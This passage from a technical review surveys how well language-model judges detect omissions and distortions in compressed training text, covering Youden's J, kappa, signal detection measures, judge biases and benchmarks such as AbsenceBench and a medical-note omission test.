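Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use the inequality to design a judge that assesses whether two texts, such as summaries of news articles, appear to come from the same source, rather than which is better. They prompt the judge to look for shared details, similar topics and overlaps that would be unlikely between texts from different sources.

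Some pairs really do share a source, and the others are shuffled. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real pairs that the judge recognises as real, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of shuffled pairs that it recognises as shuffled. The score is

TPR + TNR − 1.

With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.7. A judge that guesses at random scores 0 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

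This score is a lower bound on a form of shared information based on total variation distance. That distance is the largest gap any yes-or-no rule could achieve between its acceptance rates for real and shuffled pairs. The judge in the example accepts 90% of real pairs and 20% of shuffled ones, a gap of 0.7. Since the judge is only one possible rule, the best rule must have a gap of at least 0.7, apart from sampling error.

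The data processing inequality also holds for this kind of information, so a writer can't raise the true value by distorting or trimming an honest summary. Robertson and Koyejo's method separated faithful from distorted text better than a quality judge did in nine of their ten tasks.

But a text can share information with its source without being useful. Versions A and B of the pump rule both mention a pump, a threshold of 2 bar and an emergency seal at 6 bar, so a judge would almost certainly recognise that they come from the same source, even though version A has lost the rule. Adding the manual's serial number would make the match even easier but wouldn't help anyone run the pump. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that writers could raise the score by adding source-specific detail, useful or not. They also note that the method measures agreement between texts rather than correctness, and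 that it relies on knowledge the model may lack in unfamiliar domains.

Usefulness can also rise while shared information stays the same or falls. An encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information in the classical sense, but the encrypted one is of little use to a reader without the key or unlimited computing time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to what a limited reader can extract, and under this definition computation can "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't break the data processing inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what a learner with limited computation can extract from data. So a clear textbook version of a difficult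 page may teach a model more than the page itself, even if it contains less of the page's information.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Experiments on judges often pair an intact text with a damaged copy, its twin. Here are invented scores for four such pairs, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Passage | Intact text | Damaged twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

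Paired discrimination is the fraction of pairs in which the judge scores the damaged text below its undamaged version, with ties counting half. If a judge gets three of four pairs right and ties on the other, its paired discrimination is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Scoring at random would give 0.5 on average.

Someone filtering a corpus doesn't have the intact twin of each damaged text, which is why Fox and colleagues call paired discrimination a capability ceiling. A filter has to use a flag rule, such as "reject anything that scores 5 or less". The detection rate is the share of damaged texts that the rule flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact texts that it flags. Together, the two rates are the judge's operating point.

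| Texts flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 7 or less | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 8 or less | 100% | 75% | 25 points |

The strictest rule catches every damaged text but also rejects three of the four intact ones. All three rows use the same eight scores from the same judge.

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen damaged text scores below a randomly chosen intact one, with ties again counting half. There are 16 such comparisons in the table, and the judge gets 10.5 points out of 16, an AUC of 0.66. This is much lower than the paired figure because the passages differ more from one another than from their own damaged copies. For example, the damaged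 copy of passage 1 scores 8, above the intact versions of passages 3 and 4.

The difference between the two rates is known as Youden's J. It is the same quantity as Robertson and Koyejo's TPR + TNR − 1, applied to damaged and intact texts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show what it means for comparing two sets of texts. If a share x of the texts is damaged, the judge will flag a share

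y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x),

where FPR is the false-alarm rate. Suppose that one compression setting damages 10% of texts and a deeper one damages 30%. A judge with a 90% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate will flag 27% and 41%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14 because J is 0.7. This correction works only if the judge's two rates are the same at both settings, which one shouldn't assume when the texts differ in length and style.

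The results of filtering also depend on how common damage is. If 50 texts in 1,000 are damaged, the same judge will catch 45 of them and reject 190 intact ones. Its J is still 0.7, because J doesn't depend on how common damage is. The F1 score, which the FineWeb developers used to test their classifier, does depend on it and ignores the intact texts that a judge correctly passes. In one example from Collot and colleagues, F1 and accuracy were both higher for a judge that caught 57% of violations than for one that caught 76%. The second judge had more false alarms, but its J was higher, at 0.61 against 0.49. A developer who cares more about keeping good text might still choose the first.

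### Stricter prompts

Changing a prompt can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Fox and colleagues compared two prompts on the medical texts without sources, identical except that one also told the judge to check whether the text was complete. The added instruction raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The detection rate alone would have suggested that the longer prompt was better. The AUCs for the two prompts were almost the same, at 0.800 and 0.811, and with thresholds set to allow 10% false alarms, both prompts caught the same share of errors. The texts had no omissions, so the extra instruction mainly made the judge more likely to flag any text.

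Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates these two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F), c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge separates damaged texts from intact ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the judge needs before it flags a text, so a lower c means it flags more readily. Between Fox and colleagues' two prompts, c fell from −0.62 to −1.23, while d′ rose only from 1.10 to 1.24. That small gain is doubtful because J fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The formulas assume that scores for damaged and intact texts have the same spread. AUC does not require this assumption, as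 *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, so it is safer to use when a judge gives graded scores.

The criterion can shift even when the prompt and the evidence stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They varied how much the recommendation said about the checks behind it and whether each review named its restaurant. Detection was already at 99.3% when the recommendation didn't describe any checks, so it could hardly improve. But in the most affected model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the description grew more detailed. Two stronger models barely changed.

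Compression could shift a judge's criterion in the same way. If a judge flags more texts at 8:1 than at 4:1, it may have detected more losses, or it may be penalizing terse writing. Telling these apart requires testing the judge on both damaged texts and short texts that have lost nothing important, such as version B.

In other cases, no threshold separates good answers from bad ones well. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared judges' scores for medical chatbot answers that clinicians had labelled complete or incomplete. On one of its two datasets, every judge had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56, so a stricter threshold would have rejected complete and incomplete answers at nearly the same rate.

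## Studies of judges' agreement and consistency

Most research on judges tests whether their verdicts match people's. It follows the approach Zheng and colleagues took in 2023 with MT-Bench, a test in which judges and people compare pairs of answers from chat assistants. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) recounts that GPT-4's verdicts agreed well with human preferences overall, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. But the early studies also found that a judge may favour an answer because of its position (position bias), because of its length (verbosity bias) or because the judge wrote it (self-preference).

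### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high even when a judge is little better than guessing. Suppose a person and a judge each accept 90% of texts, independently of each other. Both accept 81% of the texts and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. If the two raters agree on 85% of texts and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. If each rater accepted half of the texts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

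With 1,000 texts, the first case looks like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 825 | 75 |
| Person rejects | 75 | 25 |

The judge rejects 25 of the 100 texts that the person rejected. Rejecting 10% of texts at random would catch about ten of them, so the judge does better than chance, but 85% agreement is a poor guide to how much bad text gets through.

Norman and colleagues report both raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement averaged 38.6 percentage points higher than kappa. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If people chose "first", "second" and "tie" equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and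 kappa apparently includes them, so the judges' trouble with ties probably explains much of the gap.

People don't agree perfectly either, so a judge's kappa should be compared with a human kappa. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the best judge reached 0.75 on one set of general comparisons, while people reached 0.92. On a set of technical answers, the best judge reached 0.62 and people reached 0.56.

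### Preference and correctness

A judge's rank depends heavily on the test. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness instead of preference. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the largest shift reported in the paper's abstract is 14.

Kappa on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences could move a judge several places in the ranking. On JudgeBench, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) had almost identical kappas on MT-Bench, but their kappas on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61.

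Whether a compressed text keeps an exception is also a matter of correctness, so JudgeBench is probably the better guide. Its results are encouraging for the strongest judges, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching a kappa of 0.88. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and those models might do better with it on. But JudgeBench items cover mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, and none requires comparing a source with a shorter version.

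### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias varied widely among Norman and colleagues' judges. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias and the highest repeatability, at 0.992, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were within 0.2 percentage points of an even split.

Many judges were more sensitive to the order of the answers when the comparisons were harder. Swapping the two answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The share rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Showing each pair in both orders, as QuRating does, cancels much of this bias. A filter that scores one text at a time doesn't have this form of it.

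Length bias may have shrunk a great deal since 2023. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they caution that this comes from a single prompt and a single way of measuring the bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless filler to answers and still found a verbosity bias of about 0.13 for MiniMax's models and 0.55 for the smallest Qwen model. The two measures aren't on the same scale, and a judge could ignore ordinary differences in length but still favor padded answers. With compressed text, either bias could be mistaken for sensitivity to omissions.

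These studies provide less evidence on self-preference. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer in the first position on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, but it had also written one of the answers in each pair. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result. Self-preference matters for synthetic text because the same model may write a text and then grade it, as in CLaRa.

### Small changes to the prompt or text

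In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether trivial edits to a prompt change how a judge measures quality. They gave seven judges the original prompt and versions with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The researchers used it to separate a text's quality from the prompt's effect.

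A judge had to meet two conditions. The spread of estimated quality among texts with the same score had to vary by no more than about 10% across prompts, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to come from differences between texts rather than from uncertainty in the estimates. No judge met both conditions on every criterion.

Some of the texts were news summaries from the SummEval collection, which are closer to compressed training text than chat answers are. One of SummEval's criteria is consistency, meaning that a summary agrees with its source. Only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout met both conditions on this criterion, and four of the seven judges fell short of the 70% mark. The judges' ability may only partly explain this, because the share also falls when the summaries differ little in quality.

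Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, changed the graded texts instead. Their software, from the research organisation RAND, rewrites texts and checks whether a judge gives the expected score. They tested four judges, with about ten texts per test on most benchmarks, and concluded that layout changes disrupted the judges' scoring more than paraphrasing did. On student essays scored from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected score 60% of the time after paraphrasing and between 35% and 52.5% of the time after changes to spacing or indentation.

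The essay results only weakly support that conclusion, because the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unaltered copies. Much of the problem seems to be the difficulty of matching an exact score on a six-point scale. The judges' average errors on those copies ranged from 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Dev and colleagues also shortened some texts while trying to preserve their content. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about dangerous requests, the judges gave the expected verdict on 72.5% of the shortened responses, against 83% of unaltered copies. On the essays, the shortened versions did better than the unaltered copies, at 47.5%. With so few texts, it is hard to tell whether the judges penalise brevity.

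Another test used responses rewritten to clearly break the grading rules while keeping the same topic and structure. The judges gave the right yes-or-no verdict 50% of the time on FORTRESS, which is no better than chance, and 63% of the time on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful content. The samples are tiny, and some rewrites may have been faulty, although another model had validated them and people had reviewed them. If the result holds up, it suggests that judges would struggle to catch a text like version A, which also keeps its source's topic and structure.

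### Repeating a judgment

Yagubyan measured random variation by having two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the answers to each of 29 questions 50 times and also score each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict for the question, but on about half of the questions the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

Yagubyan then calculated how many repeats it takes to recover the 50-trial majority verdict:

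| Questions | For 90% probability | For 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Steady (under 10% of verdicts against the majority) | 1 | 3 |
| Unsteady (10% or more) | 15 | more than 50 |

A single trial recovered the verdict 86.6% of the time. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so judges would probably need fewer repeats when one text is plainly worse.

Separate scores also varied, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points for a single score on the 10-point scale. If losing an exception lowers a text's score from 8 to 7, one score won't reliably reveal the loss. Averaging 11 scores would cut the margin to about 0.4 points if the variation is random, but scoring billions of texts 11 times each would be expensive.

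A cheaper option is to set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. This reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. It also can't prevent verdicts from varying with the choice of prompt or judge. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions, a kappa of 0.51.

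### Juries

Repeating a judgment reveals the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. A majority vote corrects errors only if the votes don't all share them. If five votes each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* adjusts this calculation for correlated errors. Let p be a single judge's accuracy and ρ the correlation between the errors of its repeated votes. Each text has its own probability q that the judge is right, where

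q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1.

When ρ is high, most values of q are close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets a given text right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, a five-vote majority is right about 81% of the time, compared with 80% for a single vote.

The correlation in this example is realistic. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's judges and above 0.94 for Qwen's. The adjusted formula predicted these juries' accuracy to within two percentage points, while the formula for independent votes was typically off by eight or nine.

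Combining different models helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Dev and colleagues found that their best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time on records of AI agents at work, the same rate as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. A panel is still useful for reducing random variation, but its vote will be wrong if every member overlooks the same missing exception.

### Finding the rare bad text

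Filtering depends more on finding bad texts, which may be rare, than on ranking good ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this task with panels of model judges and crowdworkers. Both had difficulty identifying poor texts, though the models did better overall. Panels of the strongest models agreed with developers' careful judgments of poor quality more closely than panels of cheaper models did. Earlier work on short factual answers had not found that difference, so cheap judges' success there may not carry over to longer texts.

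Scores for writing quality are only a rough guide to how many problems a text has. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared scores from a model trained to rate writing with the number of problems annotators had marked. Texts with more problems tended to score lower, but the correlation was −0.48 for news articles and only −0.19 for texts from the MS MARCO collection. A filter based on such scores would let many flawed texts through, especially from MS MARCO.

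### From chat answers to compressed text

Most of these studies concern chat answers and overall preference. A judge can agree with people about which answer is better without noticing that a condition has been lost, particularly if the people didn't look for it either. Studies of agreement on text like that in training sets are harder to find. One undated benchmark, *LLM accuracy at rating text quality on a 1–6 scale*, uses web pages from FineWeb, but DeepSeek V3.2 supplied the scores and Gemini 3 Flash verified them, so it measures how closely judges agree with other models, which may miss the same errors.

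Experts who look for missing logic can reach a very different verdict from a model judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. Their answers resembled authentic legal documents, but the human examiners found "cardinal errors" that revealed a lack of legal logic. Another model also graded the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. This is only one exam, but fluent compressed text carries the same risk of combining polished prose with poor reasoning.

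*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is the agreement study closest to the task of grading compressed text. In it, 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters rated 1,600 SummEval summaries. The models' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the larger models and expert raters.

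They then compared each rating with their statistical model's prediction, which is based on the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. They called a case hard if the actual ratings differed from the predictions by more than the median amount for that group of raters. The language models' ratings were least predictable on consistency, the criterion that depends most on checking the source, where 74.7% of cases were hard for the models and 50.8% for people. On coherence, which a rater can mostly judge from the summary alone, 34.8% of cases were hard for the models and 57.3% for people.

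Access to the source can still change a judge's verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a judge flagged a faulty answer only when it was also given the three passages the answer was based on. But a high score for consistency doesn't mean that a summary is complete. Version C of the pump rule would deserve full marks for consistency even though it is nearly empty.

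## Experiments that remove content from text

Researchers can test more directly whether judges detect missing content by removing some from a text on purpose, so that they know what is missing. Agreement studies can't settle the question, because nobody knows exactly what the graded texts lack. Experiments have removed lines of text, facts, and conditions and hedges. The most careful ones removed facts, but those that removed conditions and hedges come closest to testing the loss of logical content.

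### Missing lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks use poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes from GitHub. They average about 5,000 tokens, counting both versions of the document. An ordinary program that compares files line by line would solve all of them.

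None of the 14 models came close overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%, both with reasoning turned on. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. Code was the hardest material, and no model scored above 40.0% on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.9% on code, compared with 95.4% on number sequences. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

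Models find added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted text from a *Harry Potter* dataset into the poems and code at the same rate, three models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. On missing lines, the same three averaged 45.5% on the poems and 32.0% on the code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a sentence from *Harry Potter* stands out in code, while a deleted line of verse resembles the lines around it.

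The researchers suspect that the attention mechanism is the cause, because a model can attend to an added line but a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Markers also aren't a practical fix for compressed text, since a developer would first have to know where the gaps were.

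In another experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the share of missing lines between 0 and 50%. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. The researchers suggest that long gaps are easier because the model can recite several missing lines in a row. Part of the pattern may come from how F1 is calculated. If a model lists 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists 5% of the lines still present, its F1 on a 100-line poem is 71% when ten lines are missing and 86% when 50 are, although its error rates are the same. If the effect is real, a single exception dropped from lightly compressed text could be harder to find than large cuts.

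Reasoning improved scores slightly, from 63.6% to 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 66.9% to 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it added about 8,000 tokens per task on average, more than the task itself contained. Few developers could afford that many extra tokens for a whole corpus.

These tasks are a limited guide to compressed text because they test only whether a line is present. If a compressor works by deleting words, a program can list the deletions, and a judge only has to decide whether they matter. A fluent rewrite changes nearly every sentence, so a line-by-line comparison doesn't show what content was lost. Deleting the sentence about the emergency pump from the plant manual would make a typical AbsenceBench task, but changing "may be restarted only if" to "restart when" would not, because no line is missing.

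### Missing facts

Fox and colleagues built a test closer to summarising. Each text is a note of a medical consultation, and every judge also receives the transcript, so all the judges are source-grounded.

The researchers first needed notes that they knew to be complete. They could not use clinicians' own notes from two public collections as they were, because a model audit found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 of them, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. After three other model checks audited the list, they used it to repair the note. On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, this procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. Even after repair, 17 of the 98 notes failed the strictest final check.

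Next, they removed one fact from a copy of each note, either completely or leaving some trace of it. A panel of models from a different family had to confirm that the removal had worked as intended and that the note still read naturally. It rejected 92 of the 277 attempts, and the researchers discarded those pairs instead of fixing them. A removed fact often remained elsewhere in the note, since 32% of the facts in the intact notes appeared in more than one place.

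The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, and the main evaluation uses 495 of them. The damaged note has an omission in 293 of these and a commission in the other 202. The pairs share 112 intact notes.

Eight versions of a judge, all using the same model from OpenAI's GPT family, graded the notes. They differed in whether the prompt asked about faithfulness alone or also about completeness, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The first two columns of results give paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. The last two show how often each judge flagged a single note at a threshold the researchers had fixed in advance.

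| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Commissions, paired | Omissions, paired | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| faithfulness | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| faithfulness | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| faithfulness | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| faithfulness | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
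| both | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| both | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| both | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| both | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges detected most commissions but did little better than chance on omissions. The four faithfulness judges are a weak test of omission detection, because their prompts didn't mention missing content and a note can omit a fact and still be faithful. The four judges that also checked completeness are the fairer test, and they scored 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions but only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, even though they were given the transcript.

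On single notes, the best design that assigned scores flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of intact notes, a difference small enough to be noise. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged far more notes of both kinds.

Fox and colleagues call detection usable only if false alarms stay at or below 10%. A developer filtering training text might accept many more, since FineWeb-Edu's filter discarded about 91% of its tokens. But if 5% of a corpus had omissions like these, and the rates carried over, the best yes-or-no design would reject about a third of the corpus and reduce the damaged share only from 5% to 4.3%.

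The best scored design did better when the lost fact mattered more, at 0.683 for critical facts and 0.568 for peripheral ones. It also did better when less of the fact survived elsewhere in the note:

| What survives elsewhere in the note | Pairs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 150 | 0.690 |
| a fragment | 86 | 0.607 |
| a full restatement | 57 | 0.526 |

In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs the researchers built, the surviving mention sat under a different heading from the statement they had removed. They use this to answer the objection that a restated fact isn't really missing. The heading matters to a doctor who looks for an allergy under "Allergies", but a model trained on the note could still learn the fact from the other mention. The more relevant figure for training text is therefore 0.690, which is better than the overall 0.634 but well below the judge's 0.939 on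 commissions.

People also miss many errors, but they may not be especially prone to missing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with planted errors in messages to patients, in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. That experiment used different texts and a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test people on the notes from their own study.

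### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies, three of which are the design choices in the table of eight judges. Adding completeness to the prompt raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.052, asking for a score instead of a yes or no raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. None of these three produced a usable detector.

Repeated votes caught more of the damaged notes but also increased errors. For the judge that scored both faithfulness and completeness, asking eight times raised the share of pairs in which the damaged note scored strictly lower from 27% to 43%. Most of that gain came from breaking ties, but some ties broke the wrong way, so the share of pairs in which the damaged note scored higher than the intact one also rose, from about 10% to 16%.

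For the fourth remedy, the researchers reworded the prompt of a judge from their company's product. The prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted that line, detection fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. This was the only change of wording that improved detection without adding false alarms. Even so, if 5% of texts were damaged, a filter using this prompt would reject 13% of the corpus and again leave 4.3% of the remaining text damaged.

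The best prompt that the researchers could write by hand, a longer one with eight worked examples, was more selective. It flagged 8.4% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. Its paired score on omissions was 0.639, almost the same as that of the best simple judge, but its score on commissions was only 0.754. The researchers think that a prompt focused on omissions may draw the judge's attention away from other errors.

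The fifth remedy was automatic prompt optimisation. The optimiser, GEPA, runs a prompt on examples, rewrites it using written descriptions of the mistakes, and keeps the new version if it scores better. Starting from the best of the eight designs, it found a prompt that passed the researchers' acceptance test. On new consultations, that prompt improved paired discrimination by 0.004, which is well within the random variation of about 0.06 either way in a single run. An earlier search produced a prompt with a false-alarm rate of 9.1% on the development notes and 21.9% on new ones. A filter tuned this way needs to be tested on new text before the improvement can be trusted.

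Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one did help, and both of the study's working detectors use this approach.

### Reasoning, other judges and other texts

Fox and colleagues ran the eight judges and all the prompt searches with reasoning turned off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. They chose these settings to match the cost limits of deployed applications, but the settings could have hurt the judges' performance on a task that requires searching a long transcript. The researchers therefore reran several prompts with reasoning set to high, on 131 omission pairs they had kept out of the searches.

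| Prompt | Paired score without reasoning | Paired score with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| faithfulness and completeness, scored once | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| handwritten, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| winner of the first prompt search | 0.546 | 0.669 |

Reasoning clearly helped two of the three prompts. The winner of the first search gained the most, probably because the judge needs room to reason to follow its instruction to list the facts before checking them. The searches ran every prompt without reasoning, so their failure doesn't show that a search with reasoning would also fail. Reasoning also improved the judge's performance on commissions, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close, although the commission result comes from only 20 pairs. The judge stayed near chance on omissions whose content was fully restated elsewhere in the note.

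The researchers did not test whether reasoning would make the plain prompt usable on single notes. The main results are therefore a good guide to cheap judges that answer without reasoning first, which are the most likely choice for a large corpus, but they don't reliably indicate how well a judge can perform at its best.

The choice of model may also matter. Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap remained. But across three runs, the better design flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of notes with omissions, with false alarms of 0.9% to 3.6%. That would be usable by the researchers' standard, though it still misses about four in five of these notes. The researchers could not turn off reasoning in the Gemini service, so the improvement could come from the model, the reasoning or both.

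The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Fox works at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and Composo designed one of the two working detectors. Fox ran the experiments and was also the physician who checked samples of the material. The researchers have released the benchmark, prompts and judgments so others can check the work. They acknowledge that no outside clinicians have labelled the omissions, and they call this the main unresolved question about the benchmark's validity. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, an independent study of chatbot answers, every judge was close to chance on one dataset, which makes it less likely that the finding is specific to Composo's methods.

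Medical notes also differ from training text. Each damaged note lacks one fact out of several dozen, whereas a summary at 4:1 may lack most of its source's details. Heavier losses might be easier to notice, and results on notes written by commercial products provide some evidence for this. The best of the eight designs flagged 29.9% of the commercial notes that had a verified omission and 9.8% of those that an earlier review had cleared, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% on the constructed notes. The researchers attribute the change to real notes being less complete throughout, not just missing one planted fact. However, general thinness is easier to notice than the loss of a particular exception.

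The benchmark mainly tests facts. Some items on the fact lists state a logical relation, such as advice to come back if a symptom gets worse, but the main results group omissions by severity and surviving trace, not by whether the lost item was a condition. The results therefore can't show whether a judge would notice that two facts remain but the link between them is lost.

### Missing conditions and hedges

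Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that link with the edited scientific claims described earlier. Some edits broadened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more definite by removing a condition or a hedge such as "may", or by adding a word such as "substantially".

Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. Of the 288 edits meant to make a claim stronger or broader, at least two of the three agreed that 246 had done so, and the analysis uses only those. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. This makes the judges comparable and prevents one from looking sensitive merely because its verdicts change often.

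| Edit | Claims | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| extends the claim to a new domain | 25 | 44.5% |
| strengthens a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | 31 | 44.5% |
| removes a condition | 33 | 37.9% |
| turns one observation into a standing property | 26 | 35.8% |
| widens the population | 34 | 29.9% |
| adds an intensifier | 49 | 23.5% |
| removes a hedge | 48 | 21.0% |
| harmless changes of format, style or order | 96 | 5.5% |

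A summariser that changes "can rupture the seal" to "ruptures the seal" has removed a hedge. The judges missed removed hedges about four times in five. They noticed removed conditions more often but still missed most of them. Length may explain part of the difference, since removing a condition changed the length of a typical claim by 13.0%, while removing a hedge changed it by 4.2%.

Whether judges caught an error did not depend simply on whether it added or removed content. They caught missing conditions more often than added intensifiers or widened populations, possibly because deleting a condition from a short claim makes the claim visibly broader.

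On average, the judges changed their verdicts for 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim's coverage and 26.2% of those that made it more definite. Chen and colleagues treat this as a general difference between two kinds of overstatement. All seven judges showed it, but for one the gap was only 0.3 percentage points, and the results for individual edits overlap a good deal between the two kinds. The paper's abstract also reports how instructions to be accurate affect each kind, but a later section says the researchers did not measure this.

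All seven judges were small or inexpensive models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that mattered, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%. Given this range, a stronger judge might do considerably better.

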